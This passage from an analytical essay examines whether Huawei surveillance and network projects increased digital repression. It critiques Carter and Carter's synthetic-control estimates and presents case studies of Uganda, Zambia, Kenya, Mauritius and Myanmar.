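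### Predicting a country without Huawei

Carter and Carter used generalized synthetic control, which predicts separately for each recipient how much repression there would have been without the Huawei project. This has to be predicted because nobody can observe, say, Uzbekistan without its Huawei network. Comparing the country before and after the purchase would mix Huawei's effect with the effects of other changes, such as the spread of smartphones. Comparing it with autocracies that had no Huawei project would require assuming that repression would otherwise have moved in parallel in all of them.

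The method starts with the countries that never had a project and looks for movements over time that many of them share. One might be a slow rise in censorship as social media spread, and another a jump after the Arab uprisings of 2011. The software extracts these patterns from the scores without needing to know what caused them. It then examines a recipient's record before its project and works out how strongly that country had followed each pattern. Finally, it carries the same mixture forward into the years after the project, adjusting for conditions such as income, electricity supply, elections, coups and protests. This gives a prediction of how repressive the country would have been without Huawei, and the estimated effect is whatever the prediction fails to explain:

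effect in one year = observed score − (influence of measured conditions + country's sensitivity to each pattern × strength of that pattern in the year)

Suppose the method predicts a filtering score of 0.8 for a country five years after its project, and the experts give it 1.2. The effect for that year is the difference, 0.4. Carter and Carter average these differences over all recipients and years. They required at least five years of data before a project because predictions from a short record are unreliable. The version of the method they chose also uses the recipients' own earlier years to identify the patterns.

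The prediction assumes that, without the purchase, a country would have kept following the same patterns as before. If a hard-line interior minister took office in the year of the purchase, the method would attribute the minister's crackdown to Huawei, unless one of the measured conditions captured the change in leadership.

### The rise in autocracies

All four kinds of repression rose in autocracies. The table gives the estimates for projects worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

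| Effect of Huawei projects of $1 million or more | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online political content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

V-Dem's scores have no natural unit, so nobody can convert 0.399 into a number of blocked websites, but readers can compare it with the difference between average autocracies and democracies. The average filtering score is 0.94 in autocracies, almost exactly Uganda's score in 2021, and −1.28 in democracies, about the level of Canada or France. The difference is 2.22, and 0.399 is about 18 percent of it, so an average autocracy that took on such a project would move that much further from the democracies. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly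 be anywhere from 10 to 26 percent.

Carter and Carter describe the rise in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring as 20 to 25 percent of the difference between regimes. For filtering, the estimate reaches that range only for the largest projects, rising from 13 percent for projects of at least $250,000 to 22 percent for those of at least $10 million. This increase is mild evidence that the equipment itself matters, since a bigger contract probably buys more of it. The estimate for arrests falls instead, from 0.194 at the lowest threshold to 0.131 at the highest, where it is no longer statistically significant.

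The effects took a year or two to appear and then held steady or grew slightly. After ten years, the rise in shutdowns had reached about 35 percent of the difference between regimes, compared with about 11 percent for arrests. The delay is consistent with the equipment causing the rise, because engineers need time to install a network. A government that had simply decided to be harsher could have started at once with the tools it already had.

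The result for monitoring, the outcome closest to what most people mean by surveillance, is the least secure of the four. Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) reports estimates from a different method, which compares changes in recipients with changes elsewhere. These still show more filtering and shutdowns in autocracies, but the estimates for monitoring range from −0.063 to 0.041, and none differs significantly from zero. Carter and Carter argue that this method suits Huawei's projects less well and describe its results as broadly similar to their main ones, but the results for monitoring are not similar.

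### Are democracies safe?

Carter and Carter report "no effect in the world's democracies" in their abstract, but in the text they say there is no clear or consistent effect. The estimates fit the second description better. After projects of at least $250,000, filtering in democracies rose by 0.140 (standard error 0.059), which is significant at the 5 percent level. At three of the four higher project-value thresholds, the rise was smaller and significant only at the 10 percent level. Carter and Carter call the effects in democracies minimal, at about 3 percent of the difference between regimes. That figure is right for filtering after projects of $1 million or more, but the 0.140 rise is about 6 percent of the difference.

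The results for monitoring are a bigger problem for the claim. The estimates run from 0.186 to 0.241 for democracies and from 0.275 to 0.419 for autocracies, so the two ranges are not far apart. Most of the estimates for democracies are statistically insignificant, but that could be due to noisy measurement as easily as to the lack of an effect.

Carter and Carter analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether their results differ from each other. We can roughly test this with the published figures if we treat the two samples as independent. For monitoring after projects of $1 million or more, the estimate is 0.19 higher for autocracies (standard error 0.21), which is not a statistically clear difference. The gap in filtering is much clearer, at 0.32 (standard error 0.11), and so is the gap in shutdowns. When all projects of at least $250,000 are included, the filtering gap shrinks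 to 0.14 (standard error 0.11). The data therefore support a difference between regimes for shutdowns and for filtering after larger projects, but not for monitoring.

The results also depend heavily on which countries count as democracies. The main analysis sets the cutoff at 0.42 on V-Dem's index. When Carter and Carter lowered it to 0.33, which moves some of the more open autocracies into the democratic group, the estimate for monitoring in democracies rose to 0.394 and became significant, while the estimate for the remaining autocracies was only 0.210. They also tried Boix, Miller and Rosato's classification, which is based on whether elections are free and fair and whether enough people may vote. With that classification, monitoring rose more in democracies than in autocracies at every project size, although the estimates for democracies were significant only at the 10 percent level.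 In the appendix, Carter and Carter describe these results as essentially identical to the main ones.

The countries near the line are mostly weak democracies, and a further test suggests that they account for much of the trouble. Carter and Carter examined whether the effect in democracies depended on features such as the rule of law, the freedom to form parties and associations, and the safety of journalists. In the model for the rule of law, which V-Dem measures from 0 to 1, the estimated effect on monitoring is:

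effect on monitoring = 1.426 − 1.780 × rule of law

Monitoring would rise by about 0.54 in a country scoring 0.5 and fall by about 0.27 in one scoring 0.95, with no effect at 0.8. Filtering and shutdowns follow the same pattern. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the model assumes a linear relationship and includes only democracies, few of which score very low. It also can't isolate which safeguard is responsible, since countries with good courts tend to have free newspapers too. Carter and Carter call the findings on democracies preliminary.

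Few strong democracies received much from Huawei. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, Freedom House rated only one of the 20 largest recipients, Costa Rica, as free. An average across democracies can also hide serious abuses, such as those reported in Zambia under an elected president. If a country leaves the sample once its democracy score falls below the cutoff, the average will miss the worst outcome, in which an elected government uses its new equipment to end fair elections.

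In an earlier version of the study, which covered only Africa, Carter and Carter found that Huawei projects might have slightly reduced human rights abuses in democracies, though not consistently across methods. The global results for democracies are more mixed, with shutdowns and arrests falling slightly while filtering and monitoring rise. Cheap internet access may give an elected government reason to keep the network running, and the same network makes it easier to monitor people discreetly.

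### Experts who may be guessing

V-Dem's ratings are expert opinions, and an expert who sees Chinese engineers building a country's network may assume that censorship has increased, particularly after reading press reports about digital authoritarianism. To test for this, Carter and Carter examined Chinese development aid, arms sales and official finance. If the experts were reacting to China's presence, these should also appear to raise digital repression.

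The article reports no evidence that other Chinese activities are associated with more digital repression, but its appendix contains some. Of the 24 estimates for these activities, five are positive and significant at the 5 percent level, when chance would produce about one. Three of the five concern monitoring, which governments conduct in secret and experts find hardest to observe. In autocracies, the estimate for Chinese official finance is 0.309, not far below the 0.395 for Huawei.

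Biased ratings are not the only possible explanation. Huawei's projects come from the same database as the Chinese finance data, so the two may overlap, and a government that buys Chinese weapons may really be spying on more people. But the check was meant to rule out biased ratings, and it did not. None of the three other activities had a significant effect on filtering in autocracies, which makes the filtering result easier to believe.

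Carter and Carter also replaced V-Dem's ratings with Freedom House's internet freedom scores, which begin in 2011. In autocracies, the total score fell by 3 to 4 points out of 100 after Huawei projects. Access became more difficult and violations of users' rights increased, which supports the main finding. The content-limits component, which includes blocked websites, did not get worse, so the two sources differ on filtering.

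The article reports that internet freedom improved in democracies. The score rose by about 1.8 points for projects worth $500,000 or more. When smaller projects are included, it falls by 3.2 points, and the component for users' rights falls by 5.5. Most of the estimates for democracies rely on a single year of data before the project, which is too little to establish a country's prior trend. Freedom House's scores are also the judgments of analysts, who read the same news as V-Dem's experts.

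### Any network, or Huawei's?

Repression might rise whenever internet access expands, because there is more to censor. Carter and Carter ran the same analysis for countries with above-median internet use, broadband subscriptions and telephone lines, and found no significant effects. The result for internet use is informative, with an estimate for filtering in autocracies of −0.007 and a standard error of 0.104. The broadband estimates are too imprecise to tell us much, with standard errors between 0.29 and 0.69.

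The article infers from this that the effect is unique to Huawei. But the check compares Huawei's projects with the general growth of the internet. The relevant comparison is with similar projects by other companies, because a state telecom monopoly that buys a national network from Sweden's Ericsson or Finland's Nokia also gains central control over traffic. Nobody has analyzed those sales the same way. Until someone does, the estimates can show that a large network contract strengthens a repressive government, but not that the effect depends on the network being Chinese.

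Research on ownership suggests that where the investor comes from may matter more than the equipment's brand. *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* (Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg, 2025) examined who owns internet providers in African autocracies and found that online repression could expand once an investor from another autocracy owned at least one provider. *How dictators help each other control the internet* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) adds that majority ownership makes monitoring and censorship much easier for the host government. The investor only has to not object, and doesn't need to bring any political doctrine.

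### Contracts that nobody has seen

Many of Huawei's contracts are confidential, so some countries in the comparison group probably have Huawei equipment too. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound. If repression also rises in those countries, the method overestimates how much repression the known recipients would have had without the equipment, and so underestimates the increase associated with it.

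This is correct if contracts stay secret more or less at random. But journalists can also expose Huawei deals because the police have used the equipment against the opposition. Cases of repression will then be overrepresented among the known recipients, and the estimates will be too high. The net direction of the error is therefore uncertain.

Because of secrecy, it is also unclear what the money bought. A safe city system and a computer course for students both count as projects, and Carter and Carter use a project's price as a rough guide to what it included. They expect some provisions to be far more dangerous than others, but they cannot tell from their data which ones.

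### Crackdowns planned in advance

The most difficult objection is selection, since the buyers may already have planned a crackdown. Garbe and colleagues' work on African internet providers shows how such selection can happen. They found that the more repressive a government already was offline, the larger the share of foreign investment in its providers that came from other autocracies.

Synthetic control deals with part of this problem because it accounts for each country's trend before the project. To test how well it did so, Carter and Carter withheld the scores from the last years before each project and used the method to predict them. If repression had already been rising unusually fast, the actual scores would have exceeded the predictions. The two did not differ significantly for any of the four outcomes.

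That is only weak reassurance, because the test may have been too imprecise to detect an early rise. A second test assumes there was a sizeable discrepancy and checks whether the data can rule it out. Ruling it out would usually require a p-value below 0.05, but the values were between 0.16 and 0.33. The appendix reports that the p-values are high "as desired", but high values here mean that the data could not rule out a meaningful rise in repression before the projects began.

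Data on a country's past, however complete, would not capture a sudden decision, such as the purchases that Beraja and colleagues found in years of unrest. Carter and Carter adjust for protests and coup attempts, but they cannot adjust for a ruler's intentions, which no database records. The delay of a year or two before repression rises is evidence for a causal effect, though a ruler who already planned a crackdown might also wait until the equipment works.

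The results for filtering and shutdowns in autocracies make a causal effect likely. They are similar across two methods and hold under most changes in how the study defines an autocracy. The size of the effect is less certain, and selection could account for some of it.

### Protest

Digital repression seems to work in China, where research found that the government's growing use of face recognition had limited protest, according to MIT News.

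There is little sign that digital repression rises in countries after they import the technology. Carter and Carter tested whether Huawei projects affected protests, mainly to check whether better communications had provoked demonstrations that the authorities then put down. They found no significant change in protests in either kind of regime, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall or a rise.

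A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), finds only limited support for the idea that Chinese surveillance products reduce unrest, and suggests they may even increase protest in the short term. It combines customs records and an Australian database of Chinese technology companies with a worldwide record of political events. The thesis argues that China sells the equipment for practical reasons, chiefly to build closer relations with other states, and that an attempt to spread repression this way would fail.

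The university has made only the abstract public, so outsiders cannot check the size of the estimates or how the thesis accounts for timing. Timing is crucial because unrest itself seems to prompt purchases. The finding is also consistent with a rise in repression, since a government can block more websites and arrest more bloggers without stopping its opponents from protesting.

*Infrastructures of Control* (Bartelt, 2026), a smaller study written as an undergraduate thesis at the University of Arkansas, compared Chinese exports to Ecuador and Zimbabwe with ten V-Dem indicators between 2007 and 2024. In both countries, jumps in exports were most closely associated with tighter government regulation of content. In Zimbabwe, the more authoritarian of the two, the accumulated stock of equipment was also related to several other forms of repression. Bartelt similarly concludes that the exports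 increase what a state can do, while domestic politics mainly determines how it uses that power.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the statistics add little support. Bartelt tested two measures of exports at three time lags against ten indicators, or 60 correlations for each country, using only 18 years of data. About three would appear significant by chance. One of the two customs codes also covers ordinary mobile phones, so a boom in smartphone sales would look like a surge in surveillance exports.

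### Crime

Most of the evidence that surveillance systems reduce crime comes from individual cities and their officials. In March 2026, the authority that runs Lahore's cameras said that the cameras and AI-based surveillance had helped cut crime there by around 74 percent, according to APP's *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc*. It also credited a joint strategy with the police and a separate crime control department. A before-and-after figure for one city doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the cameras rather than these other measures.

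Crime rose in Islamabad despite Huawei's system, but it was also rising nationwide, and BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* reports that half of the cameras were out of order, according to a legislative committee. Islamabad is therefore a poor test of whether working cameras deter crime. A study of repression that counts a country as equipped from the year of its contract will likewise include systems that barely function, which would make the effect of working equipment look smaller than it is.

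### Why more repression need not mean new values

Even if further research confirmed every estimate for autocracies, it would still be unclear whether any government had adopted China's political values. V-Dem's filtering indicator measures how often a government censors political information, not which information it censors. A higher score could therefore mean that a government is blocking the same kinds of website more often or that it has started blocking new kinds.

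Autocracies were already censoring the internet and jailing people for what they wrote online before Huawei's projects began. In 2000, according to Carter and Carter, they averaged 0.70 for filtering and 0.93 for arrests over online content, compared with −1.41 and −1.48 in democracies. The simpler and likelier explanation for a rise after the equipment arrived is that it helped these governments do more of what they were already doing.

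The difference between regimes is also limited evidence against the idea that the equipment carries its builder's norms. If it did, democracies should have changed at least as much as autocracies, since their practice was further from China's to begin with. But democracies clearly changed less in their use of shutdowns.

The result on monitoring in weak democracies is the most compatible with a change in governments' aims. An elected government that had never read its critics' posts might start because the new network made it easy, and come to regard it as normal. Attributing that change to China would require a comparison with buyers of Ericsson or Nokia networks, which is again missing.

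## Case studies from Africa

In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a survey of smart city surveillance in 11 African countries. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it for a network of activists, analysts and academics who study digital rights. The 11 governments had spent at least $2.1 billion in total on this surveillance, according to *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026). The table gives the survey's figures for each country, and the last column shows spending per camera.

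| Country | Known spending | Smart cameras | Spending per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
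| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | $10 million | unknown | |
| Algeria | unknown | 5,000 | |
| Rwanda | unknown | 849 | |

The country figures add up to about $1.93 billion, a little less than the headline total. The researchers looked for systems that watch public places with face or number-plate recognition, and estimated their cost partly from public accounts. IPS notes that those accounts were incomplete in all nine countries that had any, so a country may rank high because it publishes more of its spending. Senegal also seems to have paid more than thirty times as much per camera as Egypt, which means the totals probably cover different things.

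Cameras are only part of what African governments spend on surveillance. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) put the digital surveillance contracts of five countries at at least $1 billion a year, with suppliers in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel. The 11 countries in the newer survey spent their $2.1 billion over five to ten years.

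The researchers concluded that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance surveillance against basic rights. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, almost none has a dedicated law on public cameras, face recognition or AI, and the countries also lack independent oversight and strong means of redress. A person wrongly matched to someone on a wanted list would have few places to complain. The researchers want a judge to approve surveillance in advance and a body separate from the government, police and courts to review it afterwards. Since the finding applies to Mauritius as well as Rwanda, anything that restrains the police in the more democratic countries must be something other than a law written for these cameras.

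The survey found little evidence that the systems reduce crime. Court records showed few prosecutions that relied on the footage. The systems may still have some effect, since police can use footage to find a suspect who is then convicted on other evidence, but a large effect should have been detectable after five to ten years.

The evidence that governments use the cameras against their critics is uneven. In the CIVICUS interview *AI*, Wakabi said that governments across the 11 countries consistently use the systems to monitor dissent. Wakabi said the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe identify activists and protesters and watch them even after protests have ended. The claim about Mozambique is that cameras stand in areas where the opposition is strong, but those areas may simply be cities, where any government would put cameras first. For Senegal and Zambia, Wakabi said only that the threat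 of terrorism was too low to justify the expense. The survey also has no comparison group of countries without such systems, so it cannot show what the same police forces would have done without them.

Wakabi calls the cameras the latest in a long line of tools for intruding on citizens. A 2025 book by Roberts, Mare and colleagues on digital surveillance in Africa starts its country chapters with the history of colonial surveillance. If today's political policing descends from colonial intelligence networks, it is much older than any contract with Huawei. Foreigners would also have shaped how African states watch their citizens, but through decades of colonial rule, which is a far deeper influence than selling equipment.

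### Uganda

Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986, so the country offers no evidence of how a new ruler uses cameras installed under a previous one. But it has unusually good records of what the state did before it had the cameras.

Uganda's Parliament passed a law on intercepting communications on 14 July 2010, three days after bombings in Kampala. HRNJ-Uganda's *Uganda Alert* (2010) reported that people called it the "phone tapping bill", and that the security minister defended its rule that everyone must register their SIM card. The bombings may have hurried the vote, but the bill dated from 2007 (Parliament of Uganda, *The Regulation of Interception of Communications Bill, 2007*). According to the parliamentary record (Parliament of Uganda, 2010), committee members had travelled to study the systems in South Africa, where judges approve interception, and Britain, where a minister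 does. The documented foreign influence on this law therefore came from two democracies.

Uganda's *Regulation of Interception of Communication Act, 2010* follows the South African arrangement. The heads of the army, the police and the two intelligence services may ask a judge designated by the chief justice for a warrant. But the judge can grant one merely to gather information about a "potential threat" to public safety or to "any national economic interest", which could cover a strike or a large march. The security minister runs the monitoring centre. Phone companies must make their networks tappable at their own expense, and staff who refuse to help risk five years in prison. A security chief can also demand an encryption key by written notice, without asking the judge.

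The government soon went beyond the 2010 act, which covers interception on phone networks but does not address hacking into devices. In April 2011 the opposition launched "walk to work" protests over prices and police brutality. Security forces killed at least nine unarmed people in the first month and arrested more than 600. Privacy International's *Uganda's Grand Ambitions Of Secret Surveillance* describes an operation that followed in January 2012, in which the police and army used FinFisher, spyware from Gamma, which also supplied Ethiopia, against opposition leaders, journalists and members of parliament. They hid access points in parliament and in hotels, and planned to blackmail people with what they found.

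Most of these details come from one intelligence memo, whose authenticity the government challenged. Privacy International obtained other documents from separate sources, including a presentation Gamma gave to Ugandan intelligence officers in Kampala that same month. These documents are better evidence of the relationship with Gamma than of what the operation achieved. In 2013 the government invited seven companies from five countries, including Huawei, ZTE, Gamma and two Israeli firms, to bid for the monitoring centre.

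Before Uganda had Huawei's cameras, it had a broad interception law, a record of crushing protests and a secret programme of political spying that used European software. This is strong evidence of selection, in which a government imports technology that suits its existing politics.

Uganda's contract with Huawei for surveillance cameras became public in 2019. According to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, the police said the system would cut violent crime, and opposition leaders feared that officers would use the footage to find demonstrators. In both cases, the purpose would come from the Ugandan police rather than from Huawei.

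#### Huawei's engineers and Bobi Wine

In August 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Uganda's government spy on an opponent. In 2018 a police unit in Kampala had orders to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become a leading opposition politician. Six officers tried for days to get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware and failed. They then asked the Huawei staff who worked in their building for help. One officer said the engineers took two days to "puncture through" and got into a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band. The authorities stopped the street rallies Wine was planning and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

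The newspaper relied on senior security officials, most of them unnamed, and on internal police documents that named the engineers. Huawei replied that an internal investigation had found no such activity and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for it. Uganda's government confirmed that Huawei technicians were working with its police and intelligence agencies on national security, but it wouldn't discuss interception and denied targeting Wine. The confirmation makes the setting credible, but the account of the hacking still depends on officials whom nobody outside the newspaper can question. Later versions of the story add little independent support. Kisakye, for instance, reports a Ugandan campaign group's claim that the hacking led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 election, which goes well beyond the arrests the newspaper described.

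The engineers supplied skill that the Ugandan police lacked, which is a capability effect. The officers had chosen the target, received their orders and obtained the spyware before they asked for help. The newspaper found no sign that Huawei's executives in China knew of the work or approved it, or that Beijing directed it. It also found nothing special about Huawei's network that made the spying possible. Steven Feldstein, whom the newspaper briefed on its findings, thought they suggested that Chinese companies were pushing "a specific kind of surveillance agenda" and were not motivated only by profit, but these details suggest otherwise.

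African officials described a wider pattern that gives more support to Feldstein's reading. They said that Huawei technicians train security units that regularly spy on the opposition, and that Chinese officials attend sales meetings and escort African intelligence officers to the company's headquarters. Greitens and colleagues left this kind of company training out of their count of Chinese police courses. If norms spread with equipment, they could easily spread through such training, but the officials described technical help and did not mention lessons in whom to treat as an enemy.

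The episode also shows how a police force can depend on a supplier's staff. Ugandan officials said that Huawei's representatives stopped coming to technical briefings after the newspaper sent the company questions. If outsiders could learn what the unit could no longer do after that, they would have a good measure of its dependence.

#### The protests of November 2020

In November 2020, police arrested Wine and another presidential candidate, and protests broke out across Uganda. Police officials confirmed that they had used Huawei's cameras to track down some of the more than 836 people they arrested, according to a Quartz article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), a report in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, says that police arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with face recognition. An unnamed Huawei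 official told the newspaper that the company's work had ended with installation.

The police statement is the better evidence, because the force was describing its own conduct. It does not specify how many of the 836 the cameras identified, or whether officers used face recognition or just watched the recordings. The Observer counted more than 70 deaths in the riots, and The Conversation's *Political policing in Uganda and what it means for the 2026 vote* (2026) puts the toll at more than 100. Some of those arrested may have committed crimes during the riots. Even so, the police had bought the system to fight violent crime, and within about a year of its public launch they were using it against opposition protests.

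Repression in Uganda did not depend on the cameras. Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026) reports that security forces likely killed at least 16 people in four days and arbitrarily arrested hundreds around the election of January 2026. As in 2011, the targets were members and supporters of the opposition. Uganda is the clearest African case for the view that local rulers decide what the tools are used for. The evidence is strong on earlier policing and fairly good on the cameras in 2020, and none of it suggests that Museveni's government learned from China whom to watch.

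### Zambia

Unlike Uganda, Zambia changed rulers after it had acquired its surveillance equipment. In August 2021, opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema defeated President Edgar Lungu in an election.

The equipment's use under Lungu is fairly well documented, partly because his party boasted about it. In April 2019 the party announced on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" and arrest a group of bloggers. According to The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019), the four bloggers ran a news site that supported the opposition. Security officials told The Wall Street Journal that two Huawei experts had worked from a surveillance unit in the telecom regulator's offices. The experts helped the government get into the bloggers' phones and Facebook pages and stayed in touch with the police who went to arrest them in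 Solwezi, in the north-west.

The party's spokesman, Antonio Mwanza, confirmed the arrangement to the newspaper. "Whenever we want to track down perpetrators of fake news, we ask Zicta," he said, using the regulator's acronym. He added that the regulator worked with Huawei. After the article came out, the government's spokesperson called it malicious and said the constitution guaranteed privacy, according to Khaosod English's *Uganda, Zambia Dispute Huawei Spying Claim* (2019). The earlier statements are more convincing than the denial. A party may exaggerate its successes, but this one had no obvious reason to invent the help of Chinese engineers, and it published the claim four months before the newspaper's investigation appeared.

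Mwanza's "we" matters because Mwanza spoke for a party, not for the police or a court. A regulator that traces people at the ruling party's request is not independent, whatever equipment it owns. The case therefore supports equally the view that imports strengthen existing institutions and the view that rulers decide. Under either view, we would expect the request to come from inside Zambia, as it did.

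Huawei said it had done no business with the surveillance unit and had never sold a safe city system in Zambia. However, DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) lists Zambia among the company's safe city customers. This discrepancy matters little to the bloggers' case, because the officials described phones and social media accounts and mentioned no street cameras.

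There is very little evidence about Zambia after 2021. According to the 2026 survey, the country still had 1,600 smart cameras in 2025, so the system outlasted the government that bought it. In an interview, Wakabi named Uganda and Zimbabwe as countries that use such systems against critics, and faulted Zambia only for buying more than its security required. That would fit a change of use under the new government. But the omission is weak evidence that no abuse took place in Zambia, and Wakabi's broader statement about monitoring dissent covered all 11 countries.

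Records from the unit inside the regulator could settle the matter if they showed whether the Huawei experts stayed after the election, how many people the unit traced each year, and whether those people still included critics of the government. Zambia still has no adequate surveillance law, so any restraint since 2021 has depended on who was in office.

### Kenya

Kenya's government bought its system in response to the 2013 Westgate attack, under the hurried loan arrangements that Jili criticises. The first cameras must have been running within about two years, because Huawei claimed they had cut crime by 2015.

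The system's official purpose then widened from fighting terrorism to helping the state run its cities. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) reports that President Uhuru Kenyatta's government launched a national broadband strategy in 2018 that also served as a framework for smart city technology, and that it employed Huawei to help set up the systems, along with cloud computing and AI surveillance. Such projects are meant to make cities more efficient and increase economic activity. Huawei's influence is easier to see here than in the original purchase, because the company markets this broader idea of a smart city around the world, though IBM did so first. However, the idea concerns how to manage cities, not how a government should treat its opponents.

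In 2024 and 2025, mostly young Kenyans protested against tax increases and then against the police. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the 11-country survey, reports the more serious charge that the authorities monitored activists during these protests and that several were later abducted.

The sequence of events doesn't establish that the cameras helped the abductors. If they did, this would be the most serious use of them in any of the four countries. Someone who monitors a protest can later find the organisers through phone records, the organisers' own posts or an informer. Kenya may also have had other tools. DW reports that Citizen Lab found traces of the Israeli spyware Pegasus in Kenya, Uganda and Zambia. The best confirmation would be a police statement like the one Uganda's force made in 2020, or a court case in which officers had to explain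 how they identified someone. Kenya's police do not appear to have made a similar admission.

Even proof that the government used the cameras against protesters would not show whether its aims had changed. Such use would seem to fit the warning that Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors gave about weak democracies, but Kenyan police had used violence against demonstrators long before 2013, so better cameras may only have made an old practice more efficient. The presidency passed from Kenyatta to William Ruto in 2022. Comparing how police handled protests under each president, with the same equipment, could reveal more than comparing the years before and after the purchase, when the threat of terrorism was also changing.

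For now, the purchase supports the view that local rulers buy these systems for their own reasons, and the contract supports Jili's account of dependence. The evidence for the first view is good because it comes from long fieldwork, although officials had strong reasons to mention terrorism and not politics. The evidence on the protests is too indirect to support any of the three views.

### Mauritius

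Mauritius has changed governments through elections several times since independence in 1968, and it has far more surveillance for its size than the other three countries. It has about 1.26 million people and one smart camera for roughly every 300 of them, compared with one for about every 9,000 people in Uganda.

The way the Safe City system began is the best evidence in Africa that a seller can shape what a government wants. Kasenally, in a study for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, found very little public information, so she interviewed members of parliament, former party officials, journalists and campaigners. One insider pointed to an unsolicited offer that Huawei made to the government in 2015. Until then, officials had been discussing upgrading the police's existing cameras. The plan quickly grew into a national Safe City project, which the public first heard about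 in the 2016–17 budget speech. The government called it a pilot, with smart cameras in major public areas and along main roads.

In the other three countries the documented requests came from the government, but here Huawei seems to have proposed the scale. If ministers first wanted better cameras and came to want permanent surveillance of public places because Huawei suggested it, the company changed their aims, which comes close to value transfer. But Huawei also had a commercial reason to turn a small order into a large one, as an American or Israeli seller would have had. The account also rests on one insider, and nobody has published the offer or the ministers' reasons for accepting it.

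Mauritius is a democracy, but it bought the cameras under a contract with a confidentiality clause and did not have the safeguards that the 2026 survey looked for. There is no documented case of Mauritian police using the cameras to hunt the opposition, as there is in Uganda. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders cannot see how officers use the system.

After Mauritian voters removed Pravind Jugnauth's government in November 2024, information came out that campaigners had failed to obtain. The new government has since confirmed the full extent of its predecessor's surveillance, according to CybAfrique, a newsletter on African cybersecurity. Journalists found that Jugnauth's government had acquired tools from Verint, an Israeli company that had also been on Uganda's list of bidders in 2013. The tools connected to the national telecom network at four sites, where they could comprehensively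 intercept communications and analyse speech. Investigators arrested Jugnauth in February 2025 for alleged money laundering, not for spying.

These events partly support the view that existing institutions matter most. A working democracy did not prevent an elected government from building a system to intercept its citizens' communications. But the government could not use that system to stay in power, and its successor had the means and a political motive to expose it. Museveni's government has had no successor to do the same. The most intrusive equipment came from Israel, which also counts against the idea that the danger lies in Chinese technology in particular.

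The disclosures have changed little about the cameras. The survey lists 4,143 of them as of 2025 and still found no adequate law. The new government may be keeping them because the police find them useful, because it now regards them as normal, or because Mauritius has committed $456 million and cannot easily leave Huawei. The government, which criticised its predecessor's secrecy, could show whether the last explanation is true by publishing the contract.

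## Case studies from Southeast Asia

Control of Myanmar's surveillance cameras changed in a coup only seven weeks after the first system began operating, whereas in Mauritius it changed through an election. Myanmar is the clearest case in the region of one government buying a surveillance system and another later using it. The other three cases are an internet gateway that Cambodia announced and then postponed, a Philippine camera project whose Chinese loan was never spent, and Indonesia's phone network.

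### Myanmar

Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government began Myanmar's face recognition projects. According to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar facial recognition system threatens rights* (2021), planning for the system in the capital, Naypyidaw, dates from 2018. In March 2019 the chief minister of the Mandalay region announced a second project, designed with Huawei, to improve security and reduce crime. The Naypyidaw system started on 14 December 2020 with 335 cameras in eight townships, seven weeks before the army seized power on 1 February 2021.

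The Naypyidaw project cost $1.2 million, or about $3,600 per camera, far less than most African governments appear to have paid. Huawei made most of the equipment, and two Myanmar companies built the control centre and installed the cameras. Huawei told Human Rights Watch that the face and number-plate recognition software was not its own, and that it took no part in running the system or storing the data. It did not clarify whether it had sold cameras without the software or had subcontracted the software. If another firm wrote the software that picks out wanted people, a study of imported values should examine that firm rather than Huawei.

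According to *Myanmar's junta rolls out Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities*, a 2022 news report based on unnamed sources, the junta told Mandalay to install its camera system faster. Dahua cameras were installed that year in Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin, a region of ethnic unrest. *Myanmar extends Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities*, Prothom Alo's version of the same story, reports more than 200 Dahua cameras in the city of Mawlamyine.

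There is less documentation of how the army uses the cameras. Human Rights Watch warned in March 2021 of the danger they posed to demonstrators, but did not report any arrests that the cameras had made possible. BNI's *HRM submission to UN says Myanmar junta building 'digital dictatorship'* reports that Human Rights Myanmar, a local group, told a United Nations expert in a November 2025 submission that the army uses the cameras to watch and identify protesters. This claim is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the Ugandan police's own admission.

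A 2017 privacy act in Myanmar had forbidden surveillance and searches without a court order. The junta suspended that section on 13 February 2021, twelve days after the coup, along with the rule that police need a court order to hold anyone for more than 24 hours. The elected government had left few other legal obstacles to surveillance, since no law protected the personal data that surveillance cameras collect.

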